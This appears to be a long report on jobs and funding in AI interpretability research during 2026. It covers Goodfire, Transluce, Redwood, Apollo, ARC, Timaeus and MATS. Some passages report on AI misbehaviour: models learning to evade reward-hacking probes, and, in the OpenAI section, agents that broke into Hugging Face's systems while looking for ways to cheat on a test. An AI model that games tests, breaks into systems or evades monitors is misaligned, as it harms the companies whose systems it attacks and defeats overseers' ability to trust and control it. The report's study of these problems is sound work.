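Another Goodfire method, predictive data debugging, seems to carry less risk. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit institute that publishes its Olmo models together with their training data, described how Goodfire had applied the method to Olmo's preference training. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The training made Olmo more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the answer marked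 as better complied with such a request. It could then change those pairs and check that Olmo kept its other gains.

The method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to test for. One was that the model would be more likely to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Because people correct the data and rewards are not based on a probe's output, the model has much less opportunity to learn to evade detection by a probe.

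Goodfire also sells monitoring, so the objection is a practical problem for its business. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect the signal while the model is working. A customer who also trained a model against those probes could make them unreliable as monitors. Keeping a separate set of probes out of training would help only if the two sets rely on different signals.

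Applicants to Goodfire will find it hard to avoid intentional design. Two of the five research jobs from October 2025 were for training infrastructure, and the best-paid research job Goodfire is known to have advertised was to lead its work on training.

### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. He praised Goodfire in its first funding announcement and later joined the company. In an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, he argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

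A neuron is one of the basic units of a network. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but many did not. The best-known example, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to interpret the network.

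In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that researchers misread this evidence. He says the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. When he and others first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now blames faults in the network's design and says poor tools made them look worse. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change to the network's size or training data. He also believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, but he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

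Some readers were thrilled by the essay, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Several well-known researchers were less enthusiastic, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had defended the field against sceptics, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it gave him much reason to change his view of the field.

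Hilton and Cammarata may disagree less than it seems. Someone could sensibly label most of the neurons in a network and still be unable to say how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and said that some people had taken his claims too far.

Goodfire soon published a more technical study of language models, whose evidence the writer testingthewaters (2026) summarises in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on relatively few neurons at any moment. Most neurons seemed to have a single role, and automatically written descriptions could predict when a neuron would be active. But testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used, because an explanation is most valuable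 on unfamiliar material such as jailbreaks or nonsense, and it should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Google DeepMind's SAE probes had also been weak on unfamiliar data.

If Cammarata is right, employers would value skill in training sparse autoencoders, on which Goodfire built Ember, even less than they do now, and would value careful study of neurons and circuits more. But Cammarata expects researchers to run such experiments "at agentic scale", meaning AI agents would do much of the work that a junior researcher did in 2022.

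### OpenAI's interest

The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI also had a more urgent reason to talk to Goodfire. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to get away with cheating on a test. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

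OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. Goodfire reportedly turned the purchase down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This was a confident decision for a company that has published no revenue. Its employees can turn their equity into money only if Goodfire is sold, lists its shares or lets them sell to investors, so they too are now relying on a better offer later.

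The two companies agreed to work together instead. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs and diagnose problems in them. OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs.

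The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair. An independent assessor's main job is to tell outsiders whether a company's safety claims are true, while Goodfire will mostly be helping its customer improve a product, much as OpenAI's own interpretability team does. The agreement is therefore less useful as a check on OpenAI but better evidence of demand, because a company with its own team still wanted more of this work. Neither company has published what OpenAI pays or how many people Goodfire will send, so the agreement may account for only a few jobs.

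### What the jobs depend on

Goodfire can probably keep its present staff for years without raising more money. If each of 40 employees cost $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be $20 million a year, and the $150 million raised in February would last more than seven years. Computing costs could shorten that considerably, since Goodfire works with models of up to a trillion parameters. Hiring would also shorten it, to two years if Goodfire had 150 employees at the same cost per person.

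Investors who paid a billion-dollar price for a company of 40 people presumably expect it to grow, which is closer to the second case. If Goodfire were worth ten times its annual revenue, it would need $125 million a year to justify the February valuation. At Ember's published price and usage limit, that would take 2,500 customers running it continuously. Goodfire therefore has good reason to hire salespeople and look for large contracts. Its next funding round will also depend on sales at least as much as on research, and a disappointing round would probably stop new hiring well before it threatened existing jobs.

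Large contracts bring a different risk, because if a few partners provide most of the income, losing one could eliminate several jobs at once. OpenAI is an especially uncertain customer because it can do the work itself. Contrary Research lists this among Goodfire's main risks, and adds that big technology companies often hire away a startup's best people without buying the company. Anthropic is in an odd position because it owns a share of Goodfire and runs a larger interpretability team of its own.

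The laboratories also control access to their models. Goodfire could trace Olmo's faults to particular training examples because Ai2 publishes every stage of the model's training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, and an outside firm can study their best models only for as long as the two companies allow it. Hospitals and biology institutes are less likely to build rival teams, so they may be safer customers if they have enough money.

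Goodfire's researchers could readily find other jobs in the field, but few at similar startups. Tilde, which also began in 2024, had raised $8 million by August 2025 and was by then concentrating on tools that make interpretability models cheaper to train. Wisent, which makes software for detecting and changing a model's behaviour through its activations, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000. Together the two have raised about 4% as much as Goodfire, so venture-funded demand for interpretability researchers has so far come largely from one company.

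## Transluce, Apollo Research and Redwood Research: small organisations and changes of direction

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, recruits many of the same people as the startup Goodfire. Donors pay most of its costs, as they did when Redwood Research in California and Apollo Research in London built up interpretability teams. Both later turned to other safety work, and some of their researchers had to change subject or employer.

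### Who pays for Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce in October 2024. They argued in their launch letter that AI companies should not be the main judges of their own models' safety, because that role conflicts with the companies' commercial interests. Transluce planned to build tools for understanding models and release them openly, so that outsiders could check both the tools and the models.

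Transluce is registered as Clarity AI Research Inc. and has the American tax status of a charity. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. AI developers gave it no money directly, and it refuses any money that would let a funder control what it publishes.

These rules limit a donor's influence, but Transluce's budget still depends partly on the AI industry. Employees of AI companies can afford large gifts partly because their shares have become valuable. If share prices fell sharply, Transluce might lose donations just as the companies cut hiring, leaving researchers with fewer jobs at both.

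In its first months, from late May to December 2024, Transluce took in $6.9 million and spent $1.7 million, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. It had seven employees. More than a quarter of the spending went on information technology, presumably largely computing.

By 2026 Transluce had 20 employees, 14 of them technical, according to its advertisement for a *VP of Engineering* to build up its engineering staff. *People Operations Manager*, an advertisement posted by the recruiter EQL Tech in September 2026, gives a target of more than 40 employees within a year. If the technical share stayed the same, growing to 40 would add about 14 technical jobs, though not all of them would involve interpretability.

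It is less clear that Transluce can pay for them. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors from around the end of 2025, has a target of $11 million for the year. That is $550,000 per employee for a staff of 20 but $275,000 for a staff of 40, and it has to cover computing as well as salaries. At the time, Transluce earned about 20% of its funding and hoped to turn that income into a sustainable business. It does contract work for the European Union's AI Office, among other sources of income. Unless earnings grow quickly, a staff of 40 will need larger donations every year.

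### Training models to explain other models

In June 2026 Transluce advertised an interpretability post at $250,000 to $500,000 a year. That is more than Goodfire offers its research scientists, although Goodfire also offers equity that could become worth much more.

Transluce's *Research Engineer* advert describes the work as training "interpretability assistants", AI models that use another model's activations to predict or detect unexpected behaviour. The recruit would collect real examples of odd behaviour to test the assistants on, design new ways of training them, and make them work on models with up to a trillion parameters. Transluce wants experience in fine-tuning language models, designing architectures and creating evaluations, as well as careful experimenters who are open about what they don't know. It does not list mathematics or experience of tracing circuits.

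The tools that Transluce released at its launch relied more on the user. When one user asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", it answered zero. Among the active neurons, which the tool had grouped and described, the user found some connected with currency and Indian cities, probably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer, two. This is one anecdote, and changing a model's activity can fix an answer by luck, but the example shows the kind of explanation the tool was meant to help people find.

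It also shows why Transluce wants to automate the work. Somebody had to notice the rupees, and nobody can check every neuron for every strange answer. Transluce believes that methods using a lot of data and computing eventually beat those that experts design by hand, so it trains AI models to do the searching and describe what they find in ordinary language, much as Anthropic's researchers train Claude to translate its own activations. This requires people who are good at training models and may reduce the need for specialists in reading neurons.

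In a comment on the fundraising appeal, Nanda praised Transluce for recognising early that this approach mattered, and for its argument that researchers can find circuits among ordinary neurons without more elaborate tools. Transluce published that argument in November 2025, nearly a year before Cammarata's essay at Goodfire made a similar idea famous.

### More work on how models behave

Transluce has always worked on more than interpretability. The dated list in its *Research* sorts most of its publications into three groups: "Training models for oversight", which includes its interpretability work; evaluations, which test what models do; and incident investigations, in which Transluce looks for AI agents misbehaving on the public internet.

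| Year | Training models for oversight | Evaluations | Incident investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2026, to early November | 5 | 6 | 5 |

All six items in the first column from 2024 and 2025 are about the insides of models, so interpretability made up more than half of the ten publications in those years. In 2026 it made up at most five of 16, and probably fewer, since some of that year's work on oversight seems to be about predicting behaviour without looking inside the model. Three of the incident investigations are posts on a volunteer blog, and counting them exaggerates the change a little. The counts also don't reflect how much work each publication took. Extending an interpretability method to trillion-parameter models, as Transluce did in August 2026, was probably far more work than a blog post about agents searching old newspapers.

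Transluce's job advertisements suggest the same mixture. One is for an engineer, with a salary of $310,000 to $500,000, and describes Transluce's speciality as behavioural evaluations of the most advanced AI systems. The engineer would work with policymakers and AI companies to find out quickly why systems act as they do. The *AI Behavior Researcher* role is for someone who understands child safety, mental health or a related social science and can help develop tests. Applicants for that role don't have to be machine-learning engineers.

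One likely reason for this balance is limited access to model weights. When Transluce launched, a reader asked how its tools could work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are secret. Outsiders can still test how such models behave by using them, and these are often the models that the public and regulators want to know about.

An AI company that gives Transluce access may want help studying its models' behaviour rather than their internals. In November 2026 Transluce agreed to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, by contrast, agreed that month to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

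### Redwood's year of interpretability

In October 2021, Redwood Research had ten staff and described itself as a laboratory for applied alignment research. A year later it was one of the best-known places to do mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers traced how GPT-2 predicts a name, and studied how small models copy repeated text and check whether brackets balance.

They also developed causal scrubbing, a way of testing such explanations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a component of the model detects only whether a name occurs twice. The method replaces the component's activity with its activity on another sentence in which a name occurs twice. If the explanation is right, the swap should hardly affect the model's answer, because both sentences contain the repetition the component detects. A large effect means the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but a small effect doesn't prove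 it right, since a different explanation might pass the same test.

In October 2022 Redwood Research invited applications for REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23 whose participants would explain behaviours of small language models and test their explanations with causal scrubbing. Previously there had been no clear standard for judging an explanation, so a reviewer had to examine each one closely. Redwood thought causal scrubbing would let many people do interpretability research at once.

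Redwood Research ran the programme partly to find possible hires, and said it might want to recruit participants who produced valuable research. It also said it wanted practice running large projects in case alignment ever needed a huge collaborative effort. It called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. A participant could reasonably have expected Redwood to be hiring in the field for years.

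During 2023 Redwood moved to AI control, and it published its main paper on the subject in December. That month Ryan Greenblatt, one of its leading researchers, said in a published discussion with Nanda that current work in mechanistic interpretability was very far from being useful and explained little of what happens inside models in the cases that matter most. He was judging the field rather than announcing a staffing decision, but an organisation whose leading researchers doubted the work had little reason to hire more people for it.

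There were already reasons for doubt during REMIX. When Redwood's researchers removed the circuit they had found in GPT-2, the model could still do the task surprisingly well because other components compensated. Redwood admitted that the field had explained almost no interesting behaviour, even in models that were tiny by the standards of the day. In 2022 it saw this as a reason to recruit more people, but after a year of slow progress it could also have become a reason to stop.

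The move also made jobs at Redwood less certain for a time. After finishing the control paper, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who also helps lead Redwood, seriously considered closing it and going to work at AI companies. Some staff asked about their job security, which was presumably low. Redwood survived, but it could have closed because a few people chose to work elsewhere, even if it had enough money to continue.

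Interpretability work continued for longer at other organisations. Five people wrote the GPT-2 study, including Steinhardt, who later founded Transluce, and Conmy, who is now at Google DeepMind. When an employer changes direction, its researchers can still use what they have learned if another organisation is hiring.

### How Apollo's team moved on

Apollo started in London in 2023 with two main lines of research, interpretability and tests of whether models behave deceptively. Each was meant to help the other. A test can show that a model deceives people in some situation, and interpretability might show why, or whether the model would also deceive people in situations nobody has tried.

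Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, led much of its interpretability work. In 2024 his team trained sparse autoencoders to preserve a model's output instead of copying its activations, so that they would not use features on details that don't affect that output. Early in 2025 the team tried to split a network's weights into simple mechanisms instead of splitting its activations into features.

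That January Apollo also published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field's unsolved problems written for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai led it, and 29 people from 18 organisations contributed. Sharkey and Chughtai, who both changed employers, gave personal email addresses for correspondence when a journal published the review that September.

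Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq had worked together at Apollo on a method for splitting up a neural network's weights. By June 2025 they were at Goodfire, publishing the next version of it. Apollo's dedicated interpretability team seems to have broken up in the first half of that year, while Apollo continued its work on deceptive behaviour. It is hard to tell from outside whether Apollo first decided to concentrate on behaviour, leaving the team to look for work elsewhere, or Goodfire first made an offer that Apollo could not match. Goodfire had new money that spring, so the second explanation is at least plausible.

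The list of contributors to the review helps to show what happened to the rest of the team. Five of the 29 were interpretability researchers at Apollo in January 2025. At least four of them had left by the end of the year:

| Type of new employer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Startup (Goodfire) | 2 |
| Large AI company (Google DeepMind) | 1 |
| Nonprofit (FAR.AI) | 1 |

All four researchers from the small organisation continued to study the insides of models, but they changed jobs much more often than three colleagues at large organisations. Over the same period, Jack Lindsey stayed at Anthropic, and Nanda and Conmy stayed at Google DeepMind.

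Eight people are too few to give a reliable rate, and they are not typical. Anyone who helps write a review like this already has a reputation and knows people who hire. The four also looked for jobs in 2025, when both Goodfire and Google DeepMind were hiring. A junior researcher who lost a similar job in a worse year might have had to move into evaluations or ordinary machine learning. The rest of the 29 worked mostly at universities, other nonprofits and AI companies, and including their moves could change the overall rate.

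### What grants pay for

A nonprofit that depends on grants often cannot promise jobs beyond the period its grants cover. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was Redwood's primary funder, and one of the foundation's chief executives sat on Redwood's small board. Such a close relationship can make money easier to get, but relying on one main funder puts every job at risk if that funder comes to think less of the work.

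FAR.AI, the nonprofit that took on one of Apollo's researchers, has spread its funding risk more widely. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. If each researcher costs $400,000 a year, which is a guess, 30 would cost $12 million a year, and $30 million would last two and a half years. FAR.AI also works on robustness and safety cases, so only some of the new posts would be for interpretability.

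Having five funders is safer than having one, but perhaps not five times safer, because foundations in AI safety read the same research and often ask the same experts for advice. If most of those experts came to share Greenblatt's doubts, several grants could end at about the same time.

Funders also influence what researchers can get paid to study by inviting proposals on chosen subjects. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas. Several concerned interpretability, including the use of activations to monitor models. An equal split would have given each area just under $2 million, less than a fifth of what Transluce later hoped to raise in a year.

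Governments have also begun to fund interpretability. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, with £15 million for research on several subjects, including interpretability. Single grants could reach £1 million, enough to employ one or two of Transluce's engineers for two years, or a larger number of doctoral students and junior researchers at a university. Such grants probably create most of their jobs in universities, where salaries are lower and researchers already have other sources of support. The American government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended an interpretability programme led by DARPA, the military research agency, but set no budget for it.

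More grant money might not create many more jobs. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, argues that the field has too few organisations able to hire people and run projects. It points out that there are many fellowships and courses to train researchers, but much less help for people who want to start organisations. EA Funds made this argument while launching its own fund, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument fits the large number of fellows looking for work, and it would explain why good applicants go without jobs while donors have money to spend.

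EA Funds wants to make small early grants, and says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project goes ahead. That sum would pay an engineer at the bottom of Transluce's salary range for about five weeks. A founder can use it to test an idea, but needs a larger funder before hiring anyone else.

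## Theorists: which interpretability employers pay for mathematics

Donors also pay for most of the field's theorists, researchers whose main tool is mathematics or conceptual argument. The large AI companies hire many people with degrees in mathematics or physics, but mostly to run experiments. A mathematician who wants to keep proving theorems has far fewer potential employers, most of them small nonprofits.

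### Two kinds of job for a mathematician

Employers advertising interpretability jobs often ask for strong mathematics without making clear how much of it the recruit will do. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms in models during training, was unusually clear when it advertised for three research scientists and one engineer in April 2026. It wanted strong mathematics from all three kinds of scientist it described, but only theorists would spend most of their time on proofs. Theorists extend the mathematics and should be comfortable proving theorems; programming helps but isn't required. Experimentalists need enough theory to follow the research, but mainly run experiments quickly, on models with up to ten billion parameters or more. Computational statisticians improve the sampling methods that Timaeus uses in nearly all its research.

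Anthropic's Josh Batson trained in pure mathematics but belongs with the experimentalists. In November 2026 Anthropic sought senior people who might make a similar move, opening a paid residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very experienced engineers. Residencies last six weeks to six months and pay at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Residents need no background in machine learning and get time to study modern AI, but they will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so a professor of topology would probably not be paid to do topology.

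### Timaeus and Simplex

Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory relates the geometry of those settings to what a network learns. Timaeus applies it in a method it calls spectroscopy. Its researchers estimate how each part of a network would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data, and use the pattern of responses to find structure inside the network. They can also reverse the calculation, a method Timaeus calls patterning, to work out how to change the data so that the network develops a structure they want.

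Jobs at Timaeus have become better paid, though not always more secure. In July 2024 it sought two research assistants on six-month contracts. Early in 2025 it offered full-time posts at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, its advertisement from January 2026, offered contracts again, at $50 to $100 an hour. By April recruits could choose between employment and a contract, at $80,000 to $200,000 a year. The top figure includes a 25% bonus for working near one of Timaeus' three hubs, and is still far below the $350,000 minimum of Anthropic's range for scientists.

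Timaeus had about 20 people by then, compared with 8 in McAleese's count for 2025. Timaeus does not say how many of them are theorists. It had three openings for three kinds of scientist, so it seems to have wanted one new theorist, but it expected that many of its best candidates would not fit a single description.

Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what information a system needs from the past to predict the future as well as possible. According to the theory, a language model that predicts text well should represent the probabilities of the possible states of the hidden process that produces the text. The theory also gives the geometric shape that these probabilities should form in the model's activations. Researchers can therefore calculate the shape before looking for it in a trained model, whereas someone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to interpret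 whatever features come out.

Simplex reports that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, naturally represent the world in separate parts, which saves space. For ten unrelated yes-or-no facts, a model that kept a probability for each of the 1,024 possible combinations would need 1,023 independent numbers, while a model that tracked each fact separately would need only ten. Simplex thinks researchers could use this to find and change small, meaningful parts of a large model's activity.

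In early 2026 Simplex advertised for research scientists who could do rigorous mathematics and also "get their hands dirty with real models and data". It preferred candidates with a doctorate or similar experience, extensive experience in machine learning and some in interpretability. Its *Senior Research Scientist* would design both theory and experiments and help decide what the small team works on next. A mathematician who has never trained a model would probably do better at Timaeus.

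Simplex belongs to the Astera Institute, an independent research organisation with an unusually large endowment, which Simplex puts at more than $3 billion. When Simplex's founder, Adam Shai, was raising money to build a team on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, he had $30,000 in grants committed. Astera's endowment could pay for a small research team indefinitely, although Astera could decide to spend the money on something else.

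### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes closest to employing people simply to do mathematics. It wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its computation, without running it repeatedly. Similarly, a person can calculate that the chance of a double six with two fair dice is one in 36, without throwing them. ARC hopes to do something similar for networks with trillions of parameters.

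The method would be most useful for rare disasters. If a model would do something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a developer who tested it a million times would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to estimate such risks. Researchers would detect structure as it forms in a model during training, and use it to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour. They would then estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, and train it to lower that estimate. ARC conjectures that such estimates can always match or beat those made by running the model, for the same amount of computing.

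People would not be able to read the explanations. When a commenter asked about chess programs, Christiano, ARC's executive director, answered that the method would never report that a program had stopped trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in games where that happened. ARC's approach is a form of ambitious interpretability because it aims to capture everything the model has learned, but it would suit few people who enjoy tracing circuits by hand.

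In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every regular behaviour of a computer program has a good explanation. He believes this, much as mathematicians and physicists mostly assume it about their own subjects. The second is that researchers can find such explanations for neural networks without much more effort than it took to train them, and he gives this less than an even chance. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet explain even the tiny networks it uses as test cases.

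A 10% chance of success can still be worth funding, because success might greatly reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control. But it is a poor basis for a long career at ARC. ARC tells applicants that its main research programme might prove mistaken within a year, which very few employers do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also grown slowly. *ARC is hiring!*, from early 2022, lists two research staff and a plan to hire one or two more. According to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC later ran a hiring round for theorists but paused it in January 2024, and expected to reopen it in the second half of that year. In 2026 ARC has five full-time researchers, a net gain of three in more than four years. Christiano now expects it to grow fast.

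Most people join the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as visiting researchers, usually for about ten weeks, according to its job posting *Researcher (expression of interest)*. ARC expects to ask about half of its visitors to stay, and offers most people $150,000 to $400,000 a year. Selection includes a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Applicants need a strong theoretical background, usually in mathematics, physics or computer science, and machine learning experience is welcome but not necessary. ARC will consider people with no research record, but expects to reserve immediate full-time offers for those who have one.

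### Temporary posts and one very large grant

Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Its posts most clearly meant for theorists are two-year fellowships run with the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. The advertised salary was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, and applications were due in January 2026. The subjects include mean field theory, which describes a huge network by the average behaviour of its parts, and the renormalization group, a method physicists use to see which details of a system still matter at larger scales.

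Principles of Intelligence's other openings that spring were less mathematical. It wanted research scientists and engineers for its ambitious interpretability division, some permanently and others on short contracts to finish conference papers. They would develop new ways to break neural networks into parts and design networks that are easier to interpret. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists can also try the subject through its six-week London residency with another organisation, Iliad, though that is too short to count as a job.

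| Employer | Theory | Known size | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Singular learning theory | About 20 people | $80,000–200,000 |
| Simplex | Computational mechanics | A small team | – |
| Alignment Research Center | Estimating behaviour from a model's computation | 5 full-time researchers | $150,000–400,000 |
| Principles of Intelligence, with the Fields Institute | Several, mostly from physics and geometry | – | C$70,000–90,000 |

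Timaeus and ARC together have about 15 theorists if half the people at Timaeus do theory, which is a guess and may be too high. Simplex and the fellows in Toronto might bring the total to 20 or 30. University departments employ more people whose mathematics is relevant to neural networks, but few of them would call it interpretability.

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and first called Sequent, may become a much larger employer. In July, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it. The foundation's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The money is for rigorous alignment research, which should include some theory. At a guessed $400,000 per researcher per year, which leaves little for computing, the guaranteed part of the grant would pay 54 people for five years.

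Coefficient Giving has guaranteed $108 million of its $160 million grant to Resolution. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving evidently thought Resolution might not find enough good people, which is encouraging for good applicants. The job site Simplify lists the grant under the name Timaeus Research Inc. This is weak evidence that the two organisations are linked, but if they are, much of the new money might go to the kind of mathematics Timaeus already does.

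The grant also increases theorists' dependence on one foundation. Coefficient Giving supports Timaeus too, and in November 2022 it gave ARC $1.25 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Principles of Intelligence also lists Coefficient Giving as a funder. Simplex is the main exception. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in mathematical approaches to alignment, several of these employers might have to cut jobs in the same year, and their theorists would have few similar employers to move to.

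### Mathematics in the MATS selection

The best numbers on how much interpretability mentors value mathematics come from MATS. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection, relates applicants' scores in five skills to the chance that at least one stream in a given area ranked them. The figures are standardised coefficients from a logistic regression, a method for estimating how several measurements together predict a yes-or-no result:

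| Skill | Interpretability | Dangerous capability evaluations | AI control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |

A coefficient of 1.16 means that raising an applicant's mathematics score by one standard deviation, with the other four scores unchanged, multiplies the odds of being ranked by about 3.2. For an applicant with a 6.8% chance of being ranked, the average for interpretability, that increase would raise the chance to about 19%. The same increase in research skills would raise it to 14%, and in machine-learning engineering to 8%.

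These differences are large but based on few people. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 people, and the regression may have included fewer of them because it used only the 325 applicants with complete scores. A rough calculation from those numbers gives each coefficient a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of at least 0.17. The gap of 0.35 between mathematics and research skills could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.93 between mathematics and machine-learning engineering is less likely to be.

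Two or three very mathematical streams out of the eight could also have produced most of the effect. Nanda's stream is not among them, and he might well put less weight on mathematics. Mentors in the empirical track also saw only applicants who had passed a MATS filter based on a general score, in which machine-learning engineering counted for 17.5% and mathematics for 7%. These applicants may have differed less in engineering than in mathematics, which would make engineering look less important than it is. The filter probably also removed some strong mathematicians whom the interpretability mentors would have liked.

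The write-up also contradicts itself on control streams. Its text has them weighting mathematics strongly negatively, but its table gives a slightly positive coefficient. The table is probably right, because MATS, in its overview of the whole analysis, describes control streams as valuing software engineering and soft skills, which matches the table, and doesn't mention a dislike of mathematics. MATS also warns there against reading too much into results from a single cohort.

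Even if the coefficient is accurate, it is evidence only about the first kind of job for mathematicians. All eight streams took applicants from the empirical track, where fellows mostly run experiments. Their mentors seem to have wanted experimenters who were good at mathematics, or perhaps took mathematical ability as a sign of general ability. Neither reason would help a theorist who doesn't want to run experiments.

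MATS also has a Theory track, which is closer to what such a person would look for. The figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* allow a comparison:

| Stage | Theory track | Empirical track |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Reached the final stage | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 |

Theory applicants were more likely than empirical applicants to be ranked (10.9% against 8.7%) but less likely to get an offer (5.2% against 6.4%). Streams made offers to about half the theory applicants they ranked and nearly three-quarters of the empirical ones. One explanation is that mentors found more good theorists than they had places for.

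However, applicants could choose several tracks, and the table counts a person in every track they chose. MATS made only 126 offers, so at least 17 of the 36 people in the Theory column must also be in the Empirical column, which leaves at most 19 who chose Theory without Empirical. Some of those who chose both may have gone to empirical streams, and the Theory track also covers more than interpretability. That cohort therefore probably had fewer than ten new places for interpretability theorists, or not many more.

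ARC runs one of the streams that clearly suit theorists. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, most of its projects are theoretical, such as inventing a method to estimate a small network's average output or finding a case in which a proposed method fails. Fellows need the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a leading university, but experience with even small neural networks is optional. ARC also asks for people who might join it full-time by September 2027, so the stream is partly a way to recruit staff.

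### Iterators now, Connectors later

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the researchers they need. In its terms, Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas by joining theory to evidence, and Amplifiers are good managers and communicators who understand the research. The first study, published by yams, Jones and colleagues in May 2024, reported on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others.

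Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators most, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, but organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed Amplifiers even more. Few employers had much interest in Connectors, although most would make an exception for someone with a long record of good ideas. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" researcher, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people with big ideas did not have good ones.

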